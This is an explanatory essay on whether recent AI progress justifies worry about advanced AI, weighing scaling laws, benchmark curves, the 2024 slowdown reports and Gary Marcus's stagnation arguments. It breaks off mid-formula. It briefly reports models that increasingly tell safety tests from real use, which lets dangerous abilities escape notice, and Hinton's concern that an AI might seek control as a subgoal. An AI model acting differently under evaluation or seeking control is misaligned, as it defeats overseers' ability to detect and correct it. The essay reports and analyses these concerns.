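# Does recent AI progress justify worry about advanced AI? The evidence, and the case that AI is stuck

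## The argument from recent progress and the view that AI is stuck

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. These systems have improved quickly since the early 2010s. Many people who worry about advanced AI compare what it can do today with what it could do a few years ago, expect the gains to continue, and conclude that much more capable systems deserve concern now. This is the argument from progress. Its opponents hold the stagnation view, which is that AI has stopped advancing, is close to stopping, or is not advancing in the ways that matter.

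Both sides use a few technical terms. A model is the program at the core of an AI system, a huge collection of numbers that turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). Nearly all current models come from deep learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts the connections in a many-layered network of simple units until inputs tend to produce the right outputs. A language model first learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to complete a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given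 time.

### The steps of the argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, made the argument plainly to the New York Times in 2023. He asked people to compare AI at the time with AI five years earlier. "Take the difference and propagate it forwards," he said. "That's scary" (quoted in Confino, 2024, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*). Hinton had long thought that neural networks handled language worse than people do. According to the Times story, reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, he changed his mind in 2022, when Google and OpenAI built systems that learned from much more data.

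Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. AI improved markedly over a recent period.
2. The improvement will probably continue.
3. Systems much more capable than today's would bring serious dangers.
4. The means of controlling such systems may not be ready in time.
5. So people have good reason for concern now.

Hinton's remark covers AI's past improvement and its continuation. He gave separate reasons for the danger and the lack of control. He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that getting more control is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, so an AI with nearly any aim might come to seek it, and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

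The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, has evidence about both AI's progress and our ability to control it. It found that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. It also found that models had begun to distinguish safety tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Benchmark scores could not have revealed this control problem.

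Rising scores support the claim that AI has improved and, by extrapolation, that it will keep improving, but they don't show that a more capable system would be dangerous. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first edition of the safety report, traced disagreement about the gravest risks partly to different expectations about how fast AI will progress, but also to different expectations about what society will do to limit those risks and how well those efforts will work.

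### A date, or a fair chance

Taken literally, Hinton's instruction is a small calculation. Write A(t) for the ability of the best AI in year t. Then

A(2028) = A(2023) + [A(2023) − A(2018)].

The calculation assumes that ability can be measured on a scale with equal units, and that AI will gain as many units in the next five years as it did in the last five. In the strong form of the argument, someone who accepts both assumptions also marks human ability on the scale and extrapolates to the year in which AI will reach it.

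Extrapolating from recent progress has a poor record. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in Nautilus, that it had not yet replaced a single radiologist. (Marcus was counting jobs while Hinton's forecast was about reading images, but Hinton had drawn the conclusion about jobs himself.) In 2024 Elon Musk projected that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) traced that forecast to the same faith in extrapolation.

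Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls being asked at a dinner the evening before the news whether such a proof was still several years off. He says he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

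The weak form names no date. It rests on a fair chance that progress continues, together with the judgement that preparing late costs more than preparing early. Let p be the chance that dangerous systems arrive before the means of controlling them, B the harm that early preparation would prevent and late preparation would not, and C the cost of preparing early. Early preparation pays when

p × B > C.

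Suppose, for illustration, that C is 1 and B is 50. If p is 10 per cent, the expected benefit is 5, five times the cost. If p is 1 per cent, the expected benefit is 0.5, and the case fails. The weak form can therefore still hold after many missed dates, but the stagnation view is a serious reply to it, because a convincing demonstration that AI has stalled would push p towards zero.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, which is part of C, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, which is part of B. As for p, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. That range is too wide to predict a date, but it is enough to support the weak form of the argument.

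The weak form may be too easy to satisfy. Almost any improving technology has a fair chance of improving further, and it is possible to imagine most of them causing a disaster. The researcher Ben Garfinkel developed a version of this worry in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He observed that electricity, the steam engine and steel all transformed the world, yet it is hard to name anything an individual could have done early on to make them turn out lastingly better. Someone in England in 1780 who wanted industry to go well for people today had no obvious way to help. In the inequality, B counts only the harm that early effort would prevent, so it can be small even when the stakes are enormous.

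Garfinkel then examined three more specific grounds for concern. AI might destabilise relations between great powers, but hardly anyone had studied how likely that was. Early decisions about AI might lock in for centuries, but history offers few examples of lock-in that anyone could have foreseen and judged. Powerful systems might cause catastrophic accidents, but the published scenarios relied on simplified stories in which a single system leaps ahead of all others, receives a simple goal and causes disaster by pursuing it. In machine learning, developers tend instead to shape a system's behaviour through feedback as its abilities grow. Garfinkel still thought AI safety was more promising than most causes, partly because fewer than a hundred people were then working on its long-term side.

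His objection works against anyone whose concern rests on progress alone, because steel improved too. Any relevant difference between AI and older technologies has to come from the steps about danger and control, where the comparison is weaker. Hinton's point about control applies to systems that pursue goals, whereas a steam engine has no goals and doesn't behave differently when it is being inspected.

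### Five ways for AI to be stuck

People who call AI stuck may mean any of five things, and the evidence that refutes one can leave another standing:

- There is no progress: new models do nothing important that older models could not do.
- Returns are diminishing: models still improve, but each further unit of data, computing power or money buys less improvement than the one before.
- An ingredient is missing: current methods lack something that general intelligence requires, and more of the same will not supply it.
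- The progress is on benchmarks only: scores rise, while the ability that people care about does not.
- The progress has no economic effect: models improve, but firms and workers get little out of it.

The claim that AI has made no progress denies the first step of the argument, and it is the easiest claim to refute. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI one of these days (Willison 2026). One such case shows little about the speed of progress, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that there has been none.

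Diminishing returns are trickier, because they are compatible with steady progress. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power law when the model, its data and its computing power grow. For computing power C the law has the form

error = k × C^(−a),

where k and a are constants. With an invented exponent of a = 0.05, ten times the computing power leaves 89 per cent of the error, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The next cut of 11 per cent takes ten times as much computing power again. Returns per dollar therefore shrink from the first day. Progress per year need not shrink at all, provided that developers keep multiplying what they put in, which depends on how long data and computing power last. A critic who shows that returns are diminishing still has to show that the inputs will stop growing, or that nobody will find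 a better method.

If the missing-ingredient claim is true, current methods will level off short of general intelligence. AI may still reach it, because researchers may find the ingredient, and the claim leaves largely open how dangerous a system could become before the levelling off. The benchmark claim is an objection to the measurements behind the first step of the argument from progress. The economic claim may be entirely correct without weakening that argument, since a system can lose its owner money and still be dangerous.

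### Gary Marcus, 2017 to 2026

Marcus, now an emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised deep learning since at least 2012 and has made most of these claims at some point. In July 2017 he published *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*, which was milder than its title suggests. In the passages preserved in the blog post *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017), he granted that AI had mastered chess, Go and poker, but complained that no machine could read reliably at the level of a sixth grader, or follow an instruction to read a story and summarise it. He blamed the lack of "top down" models of how the world works. Deep learning works "bottom up" from raw data, and Marcus wanted a new paradigm that would give both approaches equal weight, built by an international project on the scale of the physics laboratory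 CERN.

Researchers in the field did not feel stuck. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey from the same year, found that 67 per cent of them thought machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, while 10 per cent thought the reverse. These are impressions, and people in a fashionable field may overestimate its pace. But later progress has supported them. For example, people now routinely ask language models to summarise stories.

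In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". The paper opens with a remark by François Chollet, then at Google, that vision and speech had entered diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017. Most of the paper, though, is about how shallow the systems' skills were. A system that played the brick-breaking video game Breakout brilliantly failed when researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted irrelevant sentences into the passages of a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent. These experiments are good evidence that high benchmark scores hid superficial skill in the models of 2017. Marcus inferred from them that deep learning had to be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence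 (AGI), meaning machines with human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems.

Researchers mostly continued with deep learning, on a much larger scale. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, wrote fluent prose on almost any subject. Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, describes giving GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus argued that the scaling laws measured the prediction of words, not comprehension, and that they were observations that might stop holding, unlike laws of physics. He suggested that the field might already be near diminishing returns. He now said the missing ingredient was symbols, the explicit codes and rules on which ordinary software runs. His strongest evidence was a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack,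 whose maps change with every game, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

Several of the field's leaders ridiculed the essay, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Yann LeCun. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which a reader commenting on Marcus's newsletter pointed out was a significant advance on GPT-3. If "hitting a wall" meant that models would stop improving, the forecast failed within twelve months. Marcus did not accept that reading. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he said he would raise the same concerns again, and he told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That fairly describes much of the essay, but it is a far safer claim than the title, because a model can improve for many years without reaching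 AGI.

By February 2025 Marcus was claiming that he had been right and pure scaling had failed. Developers had by then turned to models that use extra computing power to reason before they answer. Marcus expected little from this approach. He wrote that the demonstrations were all in mathematics and coding, probably because developers can generate large amounts of verified training data in those fields, and he doubted that the method would work in the open-ended world. A year later Bengio and colleagues reported that the technique had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Marcus was largely right about the fields, but the gains were larger than the "mild improvements" he had credited to the companies.

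In April 2026 Marcus changed his tone, writing in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was the single biggest advance since the language model. He claimed it as a vindication. A leak of its source code had revealed a component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, built from the if-then rules of classical symbolic AI. He thought Claude Code owed its quality to combining such rules with a language model, not to scale. The leak shows that the program around the model contains many rules, but not how much they contribute to its quality. To find out, somebody would have to run the same program with an older, weaker model.

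If Marcus is nevertheless right, developers have started to add the symbols he says AI was missing, and one of the main reasons to expect a standstill is now much weaker. It still has some force, because he considers symbols only the first of several things that AI needs. But the argument from progress does not depend on scaling, so a gain counts whether it comes from a bigger network or from 486 branch points.

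Marcus's position in November 2026 was mainly economic. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he conceded that things may be improving but said they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions investors have put in. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected high valuations to end much sooner. Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, he announced that the bubble seemed to have popped.

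A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result truly amazing but gave reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already written in Lean, while medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the event to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a brute-force success that did not carry over to much else.

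The point about checking is a good one, and Marcus had already made it in 2024, when he predicted that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. The chess comparison is weaker, because Deep Blue only played chess, whereas Claude is a family of general-purpose models that, by Marcus's own account in April, is also behind the biggest advance in programming for years.

Since 2017, Marcus has kept arguing that AI lacks a necessary ingredient and that the systems are unreliable, but he has had to replace his list of things AI cannot do every few years. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, propose a rule that explains why such lists go out of date so quickly. A measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, whereas a measured ability does not expire in the same way, because later models add to it. The cranberry juice example was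 therefore evidence about GPT-3, but much weaker evidence about deep learning. Gusev and Bernal Neira acknowledge that the rule has a limit, since the trend could still stop.

### Why one year's change in a score misleads

People who say AI is "stuck" or has hit a "wall" are making a claim about how fast it is improving. It is a mistake to judge that rate from benchmark scores, as people usually do, even when the benchmark is good. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they have to flatten near both limits however the underlying ability is changing.

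An invented example shows the effect. Imagine a benchmark on which every question has difficulty 6, and suppose that a model of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

Ability now rises by exactly 2 units every year, with no acceleration and no slowdown.

| Year | Ability | Score | Change in the year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | – |
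| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.9% | +10.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 50.0% | +38.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 88.1% | +38.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 98.2% | +10.1 |
| 6 | 12 | 99.8% | +1.6 |

The scores follow an S-curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again, even though the underlying improvement is steady. A sceptic looking at year 1 sees a model stuck below 2 per cent. An alarmed observer in year 3 sees the score more than quadruple in twelve months and concludes that progress is explosive. In year 6 the sceptic sees a plateau. Researchers call this last stretch saturation, meaning that the top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them.

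The steady trend reappears when results are expressed as odds instead of percentages. In year 1 the model gets one answer right for every 55 it gets wrong. The ratio of right to wrong answers is 1 to 7.4 in year 2, 1 to 1 in year 3, and 7.4 to 1 in year 4. The odds are multiplied by the same factor each year, e² or about 7.4.

Most real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which makes scores rise more gradually, and errors in the answer key can keep the top score below 100 per cent. The example also does not prove that ability is rising whenever a score is flat. A model that scores 2 per cent may be about to improve steeply, or it may have stalled for good. Telling which requires another test on which the same models score somewhere in the middle.

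### Which observations would count

The best evidence for continued improvement is success on a task that somebody named as hard beforehand, because nobody can then pick the task to fit the result. The Riemann hypothesis is such a case. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that until November 2026 one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Marcus's objections suggest that a comparable result would be even stronger evidence if AI achieved it without expert guidance, or in a field such as biology or robotics, where no program can certify the answer. Either would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI is missing an ingredient.

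Some objections to the proof do not bear on whether AI is stuck. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people understanding, and that AI's proofs so far have not. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but models can do something in 2026 that they could not do in 2025.

The strongest evidence for the stagnation view would be several frontier models in a row that used more resources than their predecessors but did no better on tests in the steep middle of the curve. If gains were limited to mathematics and code for years, while models kept failing at the same open-ended work, that would support both the benchmark claim and the claim that an ingredient is missing. So would a simple task from one of Marcus's lists that successive models kept failing. A single embarrassing answer from one model is weak evidence. The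 economic claim is about output and profit, so a new benchmark record would not refute it.

None of these observations would settle whether capable systems are dangerous. The evidence for that has to come from what models do when they have the opportunity to cause harm, what people do with them, and whether developers can detect and stop either. A plateau next year would lower the weak form's p, but it would not remove the systems that already exist, and even Marcus does not find those reassuring. In October 2026 he warned that AI will lead to deaths and that the industry's self-regulation is not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Later that month, his *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* listed the damage he already saw, from phishing and disinformation to a wave of hacks that some were calling "Black October".

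## The slowdown reported in late 2024 and the turn to reasoning models

In November 2024, people inside three leading AI companies told reporters that the companies' newest and largest models had improved less than planned. Critics had predicted this for years.

Until then, developers had relied mostly on scaling, which means pretraining a bigger model on more data with more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). OpenAI had finished a first round of training on a very large model, code-named Orion, in September. Two people who knew about the model told Bloomberg, in a report republished by TechCentral, that Orion had missed the company's performance target and did poorly on coding questions it had not been trained on. They considered it a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. Three people said that Google's next Gemini was also falling short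 of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older Opus on tests, but by less than expected given its size and cost.

None of these people denied that the new models were better than the old ones. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes a story in The Information, which reported that Orion outperformed earlier models and was stronger on language, though perhaps not on coding. So the reports were evidence of diminishing returns, not of a standstill, and they came from anonymous employees who were comparing a model with their hopes for it.

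The employees and outside experts offered several explanations, including a shortage of data. Hu and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, that developers had used up the text that was easy to get. Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on. Companies could have models write more text, but Lila Tretikov, an investor and former Microsoft executive, told Bloomberg that this supplies quantity more easily than quality and variety. Big training runs were also fragile and expensive. They tied up hundreds of chips for months, hardware failed, power ran short, and researchers might not know how good the model was until the end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training a leading model at $100 million in 2024 and expected it to reach $100 billion in the coming years.

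### Who accepted the slowdown

The most telling statement came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, who told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He also had a stake in that claim, since his new company was working on an alternative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". Her colleague Sasha Luccioni went further, saying in Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* that making models ever bigger was bound to hit a limit. The article also quotes Marcus to similar effect. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was milder, telling Bloomberg that models would keep improving but that the very fast progress of the preceding years could not last.

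Many people in the industry agreed. In *Is AI hitting a wall?*, Heath described a San Francisco summit of about 350 executives, engineers and investors where the main theme was that AI had hit a wall and that this might not matter. Amodei was the only AI chief executive Heath heard disagree. He said nothing he had seen led him to expect a slowdown, but he did not explain why the new Opus had still not been released.

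OpenAI's Sam Altman posted "There is no wall" on X without elaborating. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both ran companies that needed investors to believe in scaling. Platformer still gave Amodei's word some weight, reasoning that many people at Anthropic worry about AI safety and would be relieved by a slowdown. Amodei was also more careful than Altman. He called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

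### What the scaling law predicts

Researchers often add a term, L∞, to the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020:

L = L∞ + a × C^(−α).

L is the average error in predicting text, C is the training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, a × C^(−α), is the reducible error, which more training can remove.

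Suppose that α is 0.05, that L∞ is 1.70 and that today's reducible error is 0.30. (The last two numbers are invented.) More compute then has these effects:

| Training compute | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.300 | 2.000 |
| 10 times | 0.267 | 1.967 |
| 100 times | 0.238 | 1.938 |
| 1,000 times | 0.212 | 1.912 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.150 | 1.850 |

Each tenfold increase in compute still removes about 11 per cent of the reducible error, but that is less than 2 per cent of the total. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.05, using a formula without L∞. A 2022 DeepMind study that included L∞ implies an exponent nearer 0.15, at which ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the reducible error.

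Returns diminish from the start with either exponent, so a disappointing model may have exactly the error the scaling law predicts, in which case its makers hoped for too much. Or it may have more error than the law predicts for its compute. A shortage of data could cause that, because the law assumes that the supply of fresh text grows with the model. The 2024 reports don't show which happened to Orion, because they describe how good the model seemed but don't give its prediction error.

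Users do not see L either. It is an average over vast amounts of text, most of which an older model already predicted well, and people who ask everyday questions will hardly notice a small improvement. A small improvement matters more on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong 2 per cent of the time, and its successor 1 per cent of the time. The success rate on a one-step question rises from 98 to 99 per cent. On a task of 100 steps, all of which must be right, it rises from 0.98^100, or 13 per cent, to 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. Someone who wants a long program written therefore gets a tool that works almost three times as often, even though someone who wants a paragraph summarised sees a stall.

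The example assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to correct one. The scaling law also doesn't specify how much a given fall in L improves the reliability of each step, so it cannot predict which abilities will appear or when. But the example does show why diminishing returns are a poor reason to worry less about risk. The Georgetown University think tank CSET made this point about policy, writing that relatively small gains in performance may be enough to "unlock" a valuable or dangerous capability.

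### Training a model to reason

OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the reports. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Hu and Tong reported that OpenAI made o1 by giving a base model like GPT-4 an extra stage of training, with data and feedback from PhDs and industry experts. OpenAI kept most of the details secret.

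The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025, along with its own reasoning model, R1. The core of it is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can check quickly and reliably. In its simplest version the procedure goes like this:

1. Researchers start with a pretrained model.
2. They give it a problem with a checkable result, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming exercise with tests.
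3. The model writes several attempts, each with its own chain of steps.
4. A program marks each attempt. It checks the final answer and the layout, but not whether the reasoning is sound.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the better ones become more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely.
6. The cycle repeats with many more problems.

"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek's algorithm takes each attempt's mark, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the marks vary. If a model gets two of eight attempts right, with a mark of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the algorithm pushes the model strongly towards the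 two that worked.

If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason why reasoning models did not make pretraining obsolete.

DeepSeek first tried the method without showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 16 to 71 per cent, and its chains of reasoning grew longer without its being told to write more. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added examples of clear reasoning and further rounds of training.

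Reasoning models also use more computation on each answer. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce several candidate answers and pick the best. Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand had once helped as much as making it 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. That figure does not carry over to language, because poker has fixed rules that a program can search through, but language models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results for a model called s1, which did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science when it used more computation per answer.

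The scaling law above has no term for the computation used to produce each answer. Developers found that they could scale this too, just as larger training runs were disappointing them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called it a second scaling law. His company stood to sell more chips if he was right, but test scores soon supported his claim.

### The scores before and after

Two benchmarks show the change well. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Guessing gets 25 per cent, and experts with PhDs got about 70 per cent on its hardest part, GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in open-source software. The model has to change the code, and a set of tests then shows whether the fault is gone. The developers announced these scores:

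| Model | Announced | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 54% | 31% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 78% | 49% |
| o3 | December 2024 | 88% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 72% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 86% | 75% |

The row for GPT-4.5 is the most instructive, because GPT-4.5 was Orion. Altman confirmed this shortly before the release and said it would be OpenAI's last model without a built-in chain of reasoning. It clearly beat GPT-4o on science but gained only seven points on software, much as the anonymous employees had said. o1, which OpenAI had announced five months earlier, did much better than GPT-4.5 on both tests. OpenAI had tried two ways of improving its models at about the same time, and the newer method, reasoning, worked better.

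The scores should be discounted somewhat because developers ran the tests themselves and did not all use the same set-up. Bengio and colleagues also warn that training data may have included benchmark questions, and that most developers do not track or disclose this overlap. Such overlap could account for a few points, but it could hardly explain a rise from 31 to 72 per cent on SWE-bench within a year, because the base models were trained on much the same internet text.

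Reports of a slowdown nevertheless continued after progress had picked up again. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. According to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, most big news sites did not mention it, and the next day the New York Times, Wired, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg all ran headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing. The writer had predicted in June that the next generation of models would disappoint, but reversed that view after seeing the new results. The essay argues that the coverage missed the progress because it had become hard to see. Few people do graduate-level science or repair large programs, and the free chatbots that most people used still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

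### The reception of GPT-5

People made the same argument again in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Expectations were very high, and Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. But OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT on the same day, and people who had grown fond of GPT-4o protested until the company restored it for paying customers. The component that sets how long GPT-5 reasons about a question also failed for part of the first day, so many people at first thought the model was weaker than it was.

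Within a week, the computer scientist Cal Newport published a New Yorker essay titled *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that pretraining had stopped producing big leaps after GPT-4 and that the newer methods were more like tuning a car than building a better one. Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

GPT-5 was a small step up from o3. In the table, it scored three points higher on SWE-bench and two points lower on GPQA, where both models were already close to the top of the scale. But its name suggested a comparison with GPT-4, which had scored about 36 per cent on GPQA Diamond in 2023, and the improvement over that model was large. OpenAI had released the improvement in stages, as GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and used the name GPT-5 for the last and smallest stage. Impressions of AI's pace based on a single release therefore depend partly on how the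 company names its models.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger pretraining runs still improve models, because it does not appear to have had one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on the reasoning stage.

Three months later Google released Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited its gains to better pretraining and better training afterwards, and said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. If so, the trouble of 2024 was partly something engineers could fix. But Vinyals was describing his own company's product, and pretraining can improve without being scaled up.

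The makers of the larger 2026 models do not publish the numbers needed to settle the matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models or datasets, according to a Fudan University digest of the 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey from Stanford. When a new model does better, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers. Continued gains are evidence against the claim that AI as a whole has stopped improving, but they provide very little evidence about whether Sutskever was right about pretraining, and he may well have been.

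### The case for limits in 2026

The idea that scaling is in trouble has more respectable support now than it had in 2024. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions. The first is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running into limits on data and compute, which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel considers the compute for frontier models too expensive and expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

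The panel's twelfth conclusion is that AI has developed at an unprecedented pace since 2021, and that if this pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising. It evidently saw no contradiction between this and its view that one method is reaching its limits, and it does not conclude that AI progress as a whole is.

More time to reason also costs money, and the case for limits is strongest here. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected data on the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured how fast scores had risen, both overall and with the cost of running the test held fixed, using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer.

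On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year among models that offered the best score for their price, but by only 0.68 with cost held fixed. For a model that starts at 50 per cent, the first rate leads to 79 per cent after a year and the second to 66 per cent. Roughly half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending on each answer. The effect was much smaller on the other two tests. Holding cost fixed lowered the yearly gain from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified and from 2.60 to 2.20 on competition mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which improves a model without directly making each answer more expensive, had helped more on those two tests.

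The finding is less solid than it looks. The SWE-bench figures rest on 13 data points, too few to rule out zero progress. Among the seven models that set a record on GPQA, holding cost fixed made no difference to the trend, but seven is also a small sample.

The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of three to eighteen, because each new record needs so much more computation than the last. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at full strength on one set of puzzles. If the price of a record answer keeps multiplying, budgets will eventually stop the increase. But because the cost of a given score is falling, what only a rich laboratory can afford one year may be cheap the next. High prices at the frontier therefore delay wider access by only a year or two, which is little comfort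 to someone who worries about misuse.

Bengio and colleagues are less worried than the AI100 panel about the supply of resources. They cite forecasts that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data, while training methods become two to six times more efficient each year. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since growth that is physically possible could still cost too much. As a rough estimate from the scaling law, with α at 0.05, 125 times the compute would remove about 21 per cent of the reducible error. Four years of the efficiency gains would raise the effective increase in compute to between 2,000 and 160,000 times, which would remove between 32 and 45 per cent. These reductions are substantial, but they don't guarantee any particular result.

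The safety report treats slow progress as one plausible path to 2030. Technical limits or energy bottlenecks could hold gains back despite the investment, while AI that helps with its own development could speed them up. Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts about which path is most likely. They also consider it unclear how far the gains will spread to fields where data is scarce and performance is hard to assess. Reasoning models give some reason for that doubt, because step 4 of their training needs a program that can grade the work.

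### From one method to the whole field

The reports of November 2024 were broadly accurate, and the conclusion that many readers drew from them was wrong. To get from "pretraining is disappointing" to "AI is stalling", one has to assume that nothing else will take over. Let q be the chance that the current method keeps delivering, and r the chance that, if it does not, another method replaces it in time. Then the chance that progress continues is

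q + (1 − q) × r.

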